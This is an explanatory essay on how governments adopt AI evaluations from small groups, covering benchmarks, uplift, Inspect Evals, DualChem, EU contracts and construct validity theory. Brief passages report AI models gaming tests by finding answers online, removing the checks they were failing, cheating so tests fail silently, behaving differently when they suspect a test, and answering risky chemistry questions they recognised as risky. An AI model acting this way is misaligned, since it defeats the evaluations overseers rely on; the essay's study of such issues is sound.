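# The validity and legitimacy of AI tests that governments adopt from small groups

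## What AI evaluations are and how governments use them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do or helps people do. Governments use evaluations to judge new AI models, and these tests often come from a few researchers, a company or a small team inside an agency. In June 2026, for example, President Trump issued *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that requires three US departments to build a classified set of tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and electronic spying agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

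### The basic terms

Many of these tests are benchmarks. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so that testers can compare one system with another. Each question or task in it is an item. A harmless item might read:

> A soup for four people needs 600 grams of carrots. How many grams does the same soup need for six people? (a) 800 (b) 900 (c) 1,000 (d) 1,200

A model gets one point for (b) and nothing for any other answer, and its score is the share of items it gets right.

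Testers use an AI test to measure an abstract quality, such as "arithmetical reasoning", called the construct. They cannot observe the construct directly, so they infer it from the score. This inference can be wrong, because a model that answers correctly may have worked out the answer or may have seen the question and its answer in its training data. To rule out the second possibility, testers can use a held-out test, whose items they keep from developers so that nobody can train a model on them.

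A threshold is the score or finding that triggers an official consequence. If an education ministry bought only tutoring software that got at least 95 of 100 such items right, the threshold would be 95. Someone has to pick that number, and the items provide no basis for choosing it.

Other evaluations measure uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than without it. *DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) gives an example from a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI built under an agreement with the US government's testing centre. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a language model and about 48% with one, an uplift of 16 percentage points. Uplift depends on what the people without the model may use instead, and it is harder to achieve if they have a search engine than if they have nothing.

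Some testers call a single set of tasks a "benchmark" and the whole testing exercise an "evaluation", while others call the single set an "evaluation" and the whole exercise a "testing run".

### How a set of items becomes a score

A benchmark can give the same model different scores because the people who run it have many choices to make. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, guides testers through these choices for automated tests, in which software marks the answers. The network includes Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China.

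Testers begin by writing down why they are testing and which construct they want to measure. Then they look for a benchmark that fits, reading the items themselves where they can. Next they set the protocol, deciding which items to use, how to word the instructions to the model, how long to let it reason, how many attempts to allow and how to mark the results. They also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. If they do, a low score in chemistry may only mean that the model refused to answer.

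A model often does badly at first because the instructions do not suit it, so testers adjust them, a process called capability elicitation. If they tune the instructions on the same questions they use for scoring, the score will be inflated. The International Network therefore advises testers to split the items into separate groups. They explore with perhaps two to five items, tune on 70–80%, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the score they report. These percentages are a rule of thumb, and a smaller share is enough for tuning when the benchmark is very large.

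Marking is simple for the soup question and much harder for an essay or a laboratory plan. For those, testers commonly have a second language model grade the answer against a list of criteria, and they need to compare a sample of its marks with human ones. They should also read the records of what the tested model did, because some problems don't show in a percentage score. Models have found answers online or removed the checks they were failing, and a model may behave differently when something in the question suggests that it is in a test. Even a score free of these problems can be hard to interpret. Manheim notes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that 90% may be excellent or merely good, and that comparing it with human scores is of little use without knowing whether the humans were experts or undergraduates and how much time they had.

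### The institutions

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It is part of the British government's science and technology department and opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It also wrote Inspect, free software that many other testers use to run their benchmarks.

Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce, and has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its renaming as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Carvao, 2025). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where most others write "AI". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation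 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and assesses the systems of rival countries. It also represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, which is an odd role for a measurement body.

NIST also runs AI tests outside the centre. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The first areas are quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

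Singapore has an AI Safety Institute, which does research and testing, and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that the government's media and technology regulator set up in 2023. The foundation maintains a testing toolkit called Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

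Standards organisations write agreed methods and requirements for others to follow, and mostly do not test models. ISO and IEC, international bodies whose members represent individual countries, work on AI through a joint committee. Manheim mentions an ISO standard on evaluating language models that is still in preparation. CEN and CENELEC do similar work in Europe and write standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request.

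### How much official force a test can have

A public body adopts a test when it uses the test in its own assessments, guidance, standards, purchasing or law. The obligations this places on people range from none to extensive.

One of the weaker ways a government can use an evaluation is to publish the results. In July 2026 the UK institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading US models that the agencies did not name averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Publication alone imposes no duty on a developer, but it may still cost the developer money, because investors can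 read the results too. In the same month, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to a US model from the previous December. Its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, then had a market value of about $65 billion, according to CAISI (2026).

Voluntary guidance goes a step further, because an agency recommends how others should test. Examples include the International Network's advice and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Testers face no penalty for ignoring either.

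A government can also make testing a condition of purchase. In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, told them to write "unbiased AI" requirements into their contracts for language models. Agencies may ask sellers how they tested for bias. A company can refuse and still sell to everyone else, but that is little help to a firm that depends on government contracts.

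The AI Act, like other European product law, uses a "presumption of conformity". A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission requested and whose reference it then published. A company may prove compliance another way, but it then has to make the full case itself.

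Test results can also trigger legal duties. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. European lawmakers listed benchmarks as one way to establish that a model has these capabilities. The law also presumes that a model has them once its training has taken more than 10^25 calculations, so the duties can apply before anyone has tested the model. US law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts these public criteria with the classified American benchmark.

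That benchmark is the current example of a test that opens the way to early government access. The access is officially voluntary, and the order rules out using it as the basis for a compulsory licence. But VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the NSA occasionally slows models before their release and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A test's legal status is therefore a poor guide to how much it can affect a company. Outsiders have had little to compare such reports with, since the administration had still not published its testing framework in mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

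### Why small groups write the tests

A small group is a research team, company, non-profit or agency unit that writes a test without needing a wider body to agree to its content. The group's headcount matters little. Scale AI counts as a small group although it is a large company. Government specialists advised it on the scope and categories of its chemistry benchmark, but a company can decide on the questions without the agreement of a parliament, a standards committee or its competitors.

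There are good reasons for having small groups write these tests. Few people know enough to write a realistic question about laboratory chemistry or software attacks, and adding people who don't would make the questions worse. Held-out items are easier to keep secret when few people have seen them. Small groups can also work faster, which matters because testers need a harder benchmark once the best models all score near the top of the current one. If a large committee took three years to agree on its items, the best models might well be able to answer most of them by the time it finished.

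Manheim also argues that policymakers who wait for a perfect test will decide without evidence, while even a poor test gives some information to people who understand what it measured. This is a persuasive case for running tests and publishing the results, but a weaker one for a purchase rule or a legal duty, where a mistaken score can shut a company out of a market or let a dangerous model through. Such rules also impose a small group's judgement about what counts as "harmful" or "capable" on people who had no part in it, and those people can reasonably ask for more justification than the group's ability.

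### Two separate questions

People can ask two questions about a test that a government adopts, and a good answer to one does not answer the other. The first is whether the test measures the right thing. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what the test is meant to measure. The second is why anyone should be bound by the result. This is a question of legitimacy, or whether those affected have good reason to accept the test's official authority even when they dislike the outcome.

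The NSA's benchmark may well be valid. VandeHei describes the agency as the only one in the federal government with the skill and staff to test the top models by attacking them, and its specialists presumably know what a dangerous hacking ability looks like. But Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a US technology policy group, objecting that the NSA applies the label through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The order leaves it to officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may receive a correct verdict with no way of knowing that it is correct.

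A test can also be adopted openly and fairly but fail to measure the ability it was meant to measure. Suppose the education ministry with the soup question invites comments on its arithmetic benchmark, publishes every item, explains why it chose 95 as the threshold and lets software companies dispute any question they think unfair. The companies have little ground for complaint. Within two years, the items and their answers have spread across the web and into the text used to train new models. The ministry then buys a tutoring program that scores 99 but cannot work out how many carrots the soup needs for seven people.

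The ministry could fix its test by hiding the items, but that would move it somewhat closer to the NSA's position. Manheim writes that tests for auditing models may have to stay private so that developers cannot cheat, but that the public and policymakers then see less of how the auditors reached their result. According to Manheim, better practice cannot fully remove this conflict.

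## How a research benchmark becomes an official test

A government can reuse a benchmark that researchers have published, pay an outside group to write a test, write its own, or borrow methods from other governments. These routes differ in who picks the test and how much anyone checks it before officials rely on it.

### Reuse of published benchmarks

Reuse is the least formal route and takes the least effort. Its main channel is Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmarks that run on Inspect, testing software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI built the collection with Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. It began in May 2024 as a handful of examples. UK AISI said at the launch that organisations had previously kept their own versions of the same tests, so they repeated one another's work and seldom had it reviewed.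 By May 2026 the collection had more than 120 evaluations.

Researchers wrote most of these for other researchers. Eight people wrote GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Six wrote GAIA, which tests whether an AI assistant can answer everyday questions that require web browsing and other tools. AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful requests, has fourteen authors, some of whom worked at the UK institute. Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, has more than twenty authors, most of them at Stanford University. SecQA, a quiz on computer security, has only one, Zefang Liu. GPT-4 generated its questions from a textbook and humans vetted them, according to UK AISI's *Inspect Evals*, the collection's catalogue.

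Until May 2026, the maintainers of Inspect Evals chose which tests to add from a ranked list of candidates. According to the project's *Technical Contribution Guide*, they favoured tests that other researchers already used, that were still hard for the best models, and that had published results for comparison. They also favoured tests whose authors belonged to a major AI company, a credible academic group or a well-known evaluation organisation, and generally turned away tests by individuals that nobody else had published or adopted. This filter is sensible for people with little time, but it uses the authors' reputation as a proxy for the quality of the test items.

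In an older guide, *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*, Inspect Evals also asked contributors for data that was publicly available or had a clear access procedure. This makes tests easy to share, but it also favours tests whose items developers can find and train on.

Volunteers did much of the conversion work. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week groups in which one manager oversaw five to ten engineers. Each contributor wrote a plan for the test's scope, scoring and verification, which the manager and a fellow volunteer reviewed. The contributor then rewrote the benchmark to run on Inspect, and a partner checked the result on part of the data. Finally, they ran a leading model, whose score had to be within 5% of the published one. Larger gaps were fairly common, because authors often leave out the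 exact settings they used. To save money, contributors often ran only a random sample, limited to $100 of spending or 10–20% of the items.

A match with the published score is good evidence that the new code does what the old code did, but no evidence that the old benchmark was any good. If the original marking key had wrong answers, a faithful copy would have them too.

The collection had few staff for its growing role. In a 2025 funding appeal, Arcadia Impact wrote that its contract with UK AISI for September to November paid £53,000, enough for 1.2 full-time posts, though it had asked for three. Users, including six people at UK AISI and two at its American counterpart, CAISI, had sent detailed complaints. Some tests crashed, and others failed silently, for instance because a model had found a way to cheat. Several private donors then gave the $50,000 that Arcadia Impact had asked for,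 so testers in two governments were relying on a tool partly funded by donations.

In May 2026 the maintainers of Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests because checking every submission thoroughly had become too much work, according to the collection's *About the Register*. Contributors now keep each test in their own public repository, and the collection links to one fixed version. Software confirms that the link works and that the name is not taken. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then checks that the code defines a usable test, matches its description and contains nothing malicious. Maintainers can overrule Claude, and contributors can type "/appeal" to alert them to a refusal they dispute. The earlier requirements on scope, validity and scoring are now advice. The maintainers plan to show how closely each test follows it and let users decide how much that matters.

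Generality Labs, another London non-profit, now maintains the collection, but the software package, UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), still names the institute as its author. An official who sees that name could easily assume that the government has vetted every test in the collection.

A listed test becomes an official one only when a government tester picks it for an assessment. Many uses are minor, such as running a familiar benchmark to check that a new model is connected properly or to make sense of an odd result elsewhere. Cybench had a larger role. Michael Schmatz, a member of UK AISI's technical staff, wrote in support of Arcadia Impact's appeal that CAISI had based its own version of Cybench on the public copy in Inspect Evals. A university team's benchmark had thus passed through a British-funded collection to the American government. Along the way, people checked whether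 the code worked and whether the scores matched, but the entry rules did not require anyone to work out what a Cybench score should mean for a decision about a model.

UK AISI has stricter rules for its own tests of autonomous systems, meaning AI that carries out long tasks without supervision. Its *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires submissions to use Inspect and follow a set template. According to Abbas and colleagues, submissions must also include checks of any custom tools and scoring software. These requirements are also about sound engineering.

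Singapore's Moonshot toolkit also comes with many public benchmarks already installed. Users choose "recipes", which each pair a set of test items with a scoring method, or "cookbooks", which combine several recipes. Some of the benchmarks come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks by about 450 authors, so not every benchmark in official use comes from a small group. Others are local, such as a test of Tamil. AI Verify, the older toolkit from the same foundation, checks systems against 11 principles, such as fairness and transparency, through software tests and questions about how the company works. Companies mostly use both toolkits to test their own systems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends Moonshot alongside Inspect but gives no criteria for what gets into either.

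### Tests written under contract

A government that commissions a test by contract can say what it wants to measure before anyone writes a question. The best-documented case is DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry benchmark. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, as the American centre was then called, chose Scale as the first outside company to assess models on its behalf, FedScoop reported. The two signed a research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal agency and a company do research together.

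Scale AI initially named mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects. It promised that developers could choose whether to take the tests and whether to share their results with the government. Scale then asked officials which national security topic to start with, and they picked chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

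Government specialists helped set the categories. Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, then wrote 600 items in those categories about ordinary laboratory work, where the same answer could help a legitimate researcher or someone with harmful aims. Reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked the items before Scale included them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company withheld the items from developers.

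The company then tested more than 30 models, which got about half the items right on average. The best got about 67%. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) also reports that models often recognised a question as risky and answered it anyway. When Scale asked models to rate how risky a question was, their ratings agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. Outsiders can read these findings and the accompanying paper, but they have to take the quality of the items largely on trust.

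Scale published the results in October 2026, 20 months after the agreement. The case for small groups rests partly on their speed, but a benchmark in this field can go from hard to easy in 20 months. DualChem was still hard, through either luck or good design, and the best models got a third of it wrong.

Its official status is still undecided. Fenkell said that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, and neither he nor Sehwag mentioned a score that would trigger any action. Setting one would be difficult. If an agency wanted to restrict models that gave too much help with dangerous chemistry, it couldn't judge from the score alone whether 67% was too much. It would also need to know what people can do with the correct answers and what they could have found elsewhere.

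In May 2025 the European Commission opened a €9 million tender for technical help with the AI Act, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The tender notice, the Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Five each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, which concern the effects of AI on society. The sixth pays for software, computing support and methods for testing AI agents.

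The contractors for each kind of risk first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm might come about and what thresholds to use. They then build tests that only the Commission may use, and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure and a report template so that different testers assess a model the same way. They brief the office on new models and incidents, and carry out larger studies, including uplift studies, on request.

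This arrangement gives contractors a say in which results should worry the Commission, whereas Scale leaves that question to the US government. The consequences could also be more serious, because the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability, according to the notice.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, leads the group that won the first lot, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI risk models. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the group will work with the AI Office for three years, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will try to bypass models' safeguards. The AI Office chose Technopolis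 Group, a consultancy, for the work on sociotechnical risks. Technopolis had already helped the office prepare its code of practice for developers of general-purpose models.

The same suppliers work for governments in several countries. SecureBio (2026) had earlier won a contract for biological tests from CAISI, and Scale AI (2025) signed a memorandum with South Korea's AI Safety Institute. According to a notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, the government bought a review of its own institute's risk-assessment methods without an open competition, on the ground that only one supplier could do the work. Suppliers who work for several governments can spread both good methods and mistakes quickly. Some may also have business with the companies whose models they test.

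### Tests that a government owns

A government that owns its test data does not depend on a contractor to keep the items secret or maintain them. NIST has taken this approach with its AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley reported that the programme itself will provide the data.

NIST has long tested face recognition in a similar way. A company submits its software, and NIST runs it on photographs the company has never seen, then publishes the error rates under the company's name. Every company takes the same test, and none can tune its software to the photographs. This has worked well enough that buyers around the world consult the results.

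AI models are harder to test this way, for two reasons. First, the correct answers can be disputed. NIST knows whether two photographs show the same person, but competent experts in genomics or quantum science may disagree about the best answer to a realistic question, so somebody at NIST has to decide what counts as correct. Second, a face recognition company can give NIST its software, while most leading AI models run only on computers that their developers control or rent. Unless the developer makes special arrangements, NIST has to send its questions to those computers. It can ask the developer to promise not to keep the questions, but their secrecy then depends on the developer keeping that promise.

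### Exchange between governments

Governments also pass methods to one another. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a best-practice document that builds on NIST's draft guidance. The document is mainly for outside testers who use existing benchmarks. The network advises them to survey the public benchmarks, write down what each is said to measure, and then ask how it relates to what they want to know. A benchmark may measure the ability in question directly, measure something related, or predict a real outcome. If it only measures something related, testers need expert knowledge or a description of how harm would occur to justify the connection.

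The network also warns against choosing what to test according to how it will be marked, since testers may drift towards abilities that software can mark easily.

The document does not cover how to write a test or interpret its results. It also excludes uplift studies, attempts to break safeguards and most of the special problems of testing AI agents, for which it points to other guides. Following it carefully should produce a well-run test, but it will not help an official decide whether a score of 60% is alarming.

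Members of the network have also tested models together. The British, American and Singaporean institutes ran a first joint test in November 2024, on one of Meta's Llama models, and a later exercise led by Singapore covered ten languages. The British and American members jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026. Such exercises are useful partly because they reveal gaps in the written instructions. Two teams can follow the same instructions and get different scores, then trace the difference to a setting that one team took for granted and never wrote down.

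Shared software makes this easier. According to UK AISI, testers in other governments have adopted Inspect, so they can exchange a test's working code as well as its description. However, members of the network do not have to accept each other's results, and the network does not approve particular benchmarks.

### What changes when a government adopts a test

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to compare models, but an official often has to make a decision about a single model. A benchmark good enough for comparing models may not be good enough for that decision.

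Suppose two models answer the same 400 items. Model A gets 320 right, or 80%, and model B gets 300 right, or 75%. If a tester treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 400 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 400) ≈ 0.029.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from about −1 to 11 percentage points, so B might be just as good as A. But the models answered the same items, so the tester can get a narrower interval by comparing them item by item. Suppose they differ on only 40 items, of which A got 30 right and B got 10. Abbas and colleagues recommend taking the difference between the models on each item and calculating the standard error as SD/√N, where SD is the standard deviation of those differences and N is the number of items. This gives 0.312/√400 ≈ 0.016 and an interval of about 2 to 8 points, so A is very probably better than B on items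 of this kind.

Now suppose a government restricts any model that scores above 78%. The item-by-item method cannot help, because there is no second model to compare with. A's score of 80% has a margin of about four points in either direction, so the government cannot be confident that A belongs above the threshold. The same 400 items are enough to rank the two models but not to decide whether to restrict one of them.

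Researchers who publish a benchmark under an open licence have little control over who uses it or for what. Arcadia Impact notes that testers use many evaluations in high-stakes situations that the original authors did not have in mind, such as testing before a model's release. The authors also have little incentive to do the tedious work that such uses require, because a PhD student gets credit for publishing a new benchmark but almost none for fixing the marking software of an old one.

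Benchmarks need a lot of maintenance. Arcadia Impact reports that some tests in Inspect Evals stopped working when a widely used data library moved to a new version. It adds that conflicts between the software packages a test relies on can also change how the test works without anyone noticing. Another benchmark in the collection, MATH, consists of 12,500 competition problems. Its data went offline after the Art of Problem Solving, an American mathematics education company, filed a copyright complaint. This is a nuisance for researchers, but if a purchasing rule depended on the MATH score, companies would suddenly have a requirement they could not meet.

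Correcting a test can also cause problems. The maintainers of Inspect Evals ask contributors to give a test a new version number whenever a change could affect results, so readers can see that scores from before and after may not be comparable. When an agency uses the test, someone must also decide whether an earlier decision still stands if a correction moves a model across a threshold.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each item is and how well it separates stronger from weaker models. They found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer give testers any information. Recent improvements were concentrated in the difficult tasks that, in theory, matter most for real-world risks.

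An overall score can hide a large improvement on a benchmark's hardest items. For example, suppose every current model gets the same 180 of 200 items right, and a new model raises the number of correct answers on the other 20 from 5 to 15. The total score rises only from 92.5% to 97.5%, even though the new model has tripled the number of correct answers on the items that still distinguish between models. A researcher who notices this can switch to a harder benchmark, but once an official rule names the old one, someone needs the authority to replace it.

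### The route for chemical safety tests

Chemical regulators have a formal process for turning a laboratory method into an official test through the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. The OECD publishes agreed methods for testing how chemicals affect health and the environment. One of these methods tests whether a chemical irritates the skin. Regulators used to do this with rabbits, but researchers developed an alternative in which they put the chemical on a layer of tissue grown from human skin cells, rinse it off and measure how many cells are still alive. If half or fewer survive, the chemical counts as an irritant.

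The OECD adopted this method in 2010, after years of work. The researchers first fixed the procedure and stated its purpose. Several laboratories then ran it on the same set of chemicals, which were coded so that staff did not know what they were testing. The researchers compared the results with existing data and identified the kinds of substance for which the method was unsuitable. Independent scientists reviewed the evidence. National officials commented on drafts of the guideline, and the member countries agreed on the final text. Under an OECD rule, a member country must now accept safety data from another member if the laboratory followed the guideline and the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice.

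AI tests go through some of these steps, but usually in a weaker form:

| Step for a chemical test | Nearest equivalent for an AI test |
|---|---|
| State the purpose and fix the procedure | Common, but the purpose is often research |
| Repeat the test blind in several laboratories | Occasional joint tests; Inspect Evals compares new code with published scores |
| Compare the results with known outcomes | Rare for dangerous abilities |
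| State where the method does not work | Up to the authors |
| Have independent scientists review it for official use | Academic review, or a contractor's own reviewers |
| Get governments to agree on the method | None; the International Network agrees only on general practice |
| Accept results from other countries | None; governments may share results voluntarily |
| Update or withdraw the method | Up to the maintainers or the agency |

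AI testers could not copy this whole process. The skin irritation test could be checked against known outcomes because regulators already had data on many irritating chemicals, but there is no such record of chemical attacks carried out with the help of a language model. The OECD can also publish its methods in full because publication does not change how a chemical behaves, whereas developers can train a model on a published test. The skin test also took several years to go from its main trials to adoption, and most AI benchmarks would be useless after that long.

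Other steps would be much easier to adopt. Before an agency relied on a test, a second laboratory could repeat it without seeing the first laboratory's scores. This might take weeks and would not require publishing any test items. The authors or the agency could also state which models, languages and uses the test does not cover. In its 2025 announcement, Scale offered developers the chance to test a model once and share the results with a network of AI safety institutes, a modest version of the rule on accepting data from other countries. This would spare developers repeated tests only if the institutes first agreed on which tests they trust.

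An agency could also decide in advance who will withdraw a test and on what grounds. For decades the OECD had a guideline for finding the dose of a chemical that kills half the animals that swallow it. It deleted the guideline in 2002, after adopting alternatives that used fewer animals, and regulators had a deadline for switching. For AI benchmarks, an agency could set a simpler rule, such as withdrawing a test once several models get nearly every item right.

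## Construct validity and what an official test must show

Psychologists in the early 1950s often lacked the kind of known outcomes that regulators had for the skin irritation test. They had tests for anxiety and rigidity but no independent record of who was anxious or rigid, so they developed another way to tell whether the tests worked. Most AI tests have the same problem, and the method suits them too.

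### How psychologists came to define validity

From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test authors should investigate before publishing a test, and it introduced the term "construct validity". Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, then explained the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) A psychologist who just wants to predict sweaty palms needs only this figure and a description of the study.

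Once the psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other people can offer rival explanations. One is that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat at the news too. Cronbach and Meehl therefore imagine more results. The scores correlate 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their friends and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They barely correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The psychologist uses a theory of anxiety to predict which of these relationships should appear, and Cronbach and Meehl call the whole web of expected relationships a "nomological network".

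By the 1990s many testers treated content, criterion and construct validity as alternatives, any one of which would do. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), combined them into a single judgement about whether the evidence supports what people conclude from the scores and do with them. On this view a test's validity depends on how its scores are interpreted and used, so a chemistry exam that is valid for placing students in a course may be invalid for deciding whether to restrict an AI model.

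Messick described two ways a test can go wrong. It can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or its scores can depend on something outside the construct. An outside factor can make a test too hard, as when weak readers cannot follow the questions in a history exam, or too easy, as when pupils already know the passage in a reading test. In AI tests, refusals lower scores and leaked questions raise them for reasons outside the construct.

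Messick also made the social consequences of testing part of validity. He distinguished harm caused by bad measurement, which is a problem with the test, from harm that follows from an accurate measurement, which is a policy problem. A developer can therefore complain about the test if it loses sales because the marking key was wrong, but only about the rule if its model really is dangerous.

Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned this broad idea into a procedure. According to Cook and Hatala (2016) in *Validation of educational assessments*, testers first write down every assumption that leads from a performance to a decision. They then collect evidence on the most doubtful ones and present the result as an argument that others can accept or reject. Cook and Hatala compare this to a lawyer's case before a jury.

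Some theorists want a stricter definition. Denny Borsboom argues that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, finds this too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave as if it did. Freiesleben also criticises Messick's and Kane's methods for offering little help in working out what "reasoning" means, and proposes that researchers start from theories of human abilities and draw up the network of expected relationships before they write any test items.

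Kane's procedure has a clear advantage for official tests because it ends in a decision. Freiesleben's criticism still applies, though, because an agency can write a careful argument for using a "cyber capability" score without settling what cyber capability is.

### Kinds of evidence, and how reliability differs

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this theory into the study of computer systems, and *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to AI evaluation. The table gives the most useful terms, with invented examples for a benchmark of chemistry knowledge.

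| Term | Meaning | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | The items cover the whole subject in sensible proportions | Chemists sort the items by topic and look for gaps |
| Criterion validity | Scores match or predict an outcome that people already trust | Testers compare models' scores with how much each model helps students in a supervised laboratory |
| Convergent validity | Scores agree with other good measures of the same construct | Chemists question the models at length and rank them without seeing the scores |
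| Discriminant validity | Scores do not simply follow measures of something else | Testers check whether the scores mainly reflect skill at multiple-choice tests on any subject |
| Consequential validity | Using the scores has acceptable effects | Officials find out whether developers have made their models refuse ordinary chemistry homework |

Messick would have disliked the term "consequential validity", because he considered consequences one aspect of construct validity and not a separate type. The AI literature still uses the term.

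A test's agreement with another measure is evidence of its validity only if the other measure is sound. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. One such product defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other products that rely on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count false arrests as crimes.

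Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result when repeated under similar conditions. Jacobs and Wallach compare reliability to precision and validity to freedom from bias. They cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability is unlikely to change that much in a year, so the score was too unreliable to judge the teacher by.

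A reliable test can still be invalid. If a benchmark's marking key contains a wrong answer, the software will mark down the same correct response every time. Cook and Hatala warn that extensive evidence of reliability cannot replace evidence on content, consequences or relationships with other measures. The temptation to rely on it anyway is strong in AI testing, because rerunning a benchmark takes little work and finding out what its scores mean can take months.

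### From a broad concept to a score

Jacobs and Wallach's clearest case of a wrong construct comes from American healthcare. Hospitals and insurers wanted to offer extra help to the patients with the greatest medical needs. Need is hard to measure, so the software predicted each patient's future costs instead. But Black patients had less access to care than equally ill white patients, so less money had been spent on them. Obermeyer and colleagues found that in one such system only 18% of the patients chosen for the programme were Black. More accurate cost predictions would not have fixed the problem, because the software's designers had treated costs and needs as the same thing.

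Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that treats AI evaluation as a problem for social science, offer a way to catch such mistakes earlier. They divide measurement into four levels. An invented chemistry test might go through them like this:

1. **The broad concept.** Officials worry about "dangerous chemical capability", which means different things to different people.
2. **The precise definition.** The agency settles on "how often the model, with its safeguards off, gives correct advice on laboratory steps that specialists have linked to serious harm".
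3. **The instrument.** Chemists write questions, a marking key and a rule for adding up the marks.
4. **The scores.** The model takes the test and gets 67%.

Each level leaves something out. The definition doesn't cover whether a person could follow the advice, and the questions may leave out the conversation that a real user would have after the first answer. An agency can accept these omissions if it knows about them. But Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers often go straight from the broad concept to the questions, so nobody can see what they left out.

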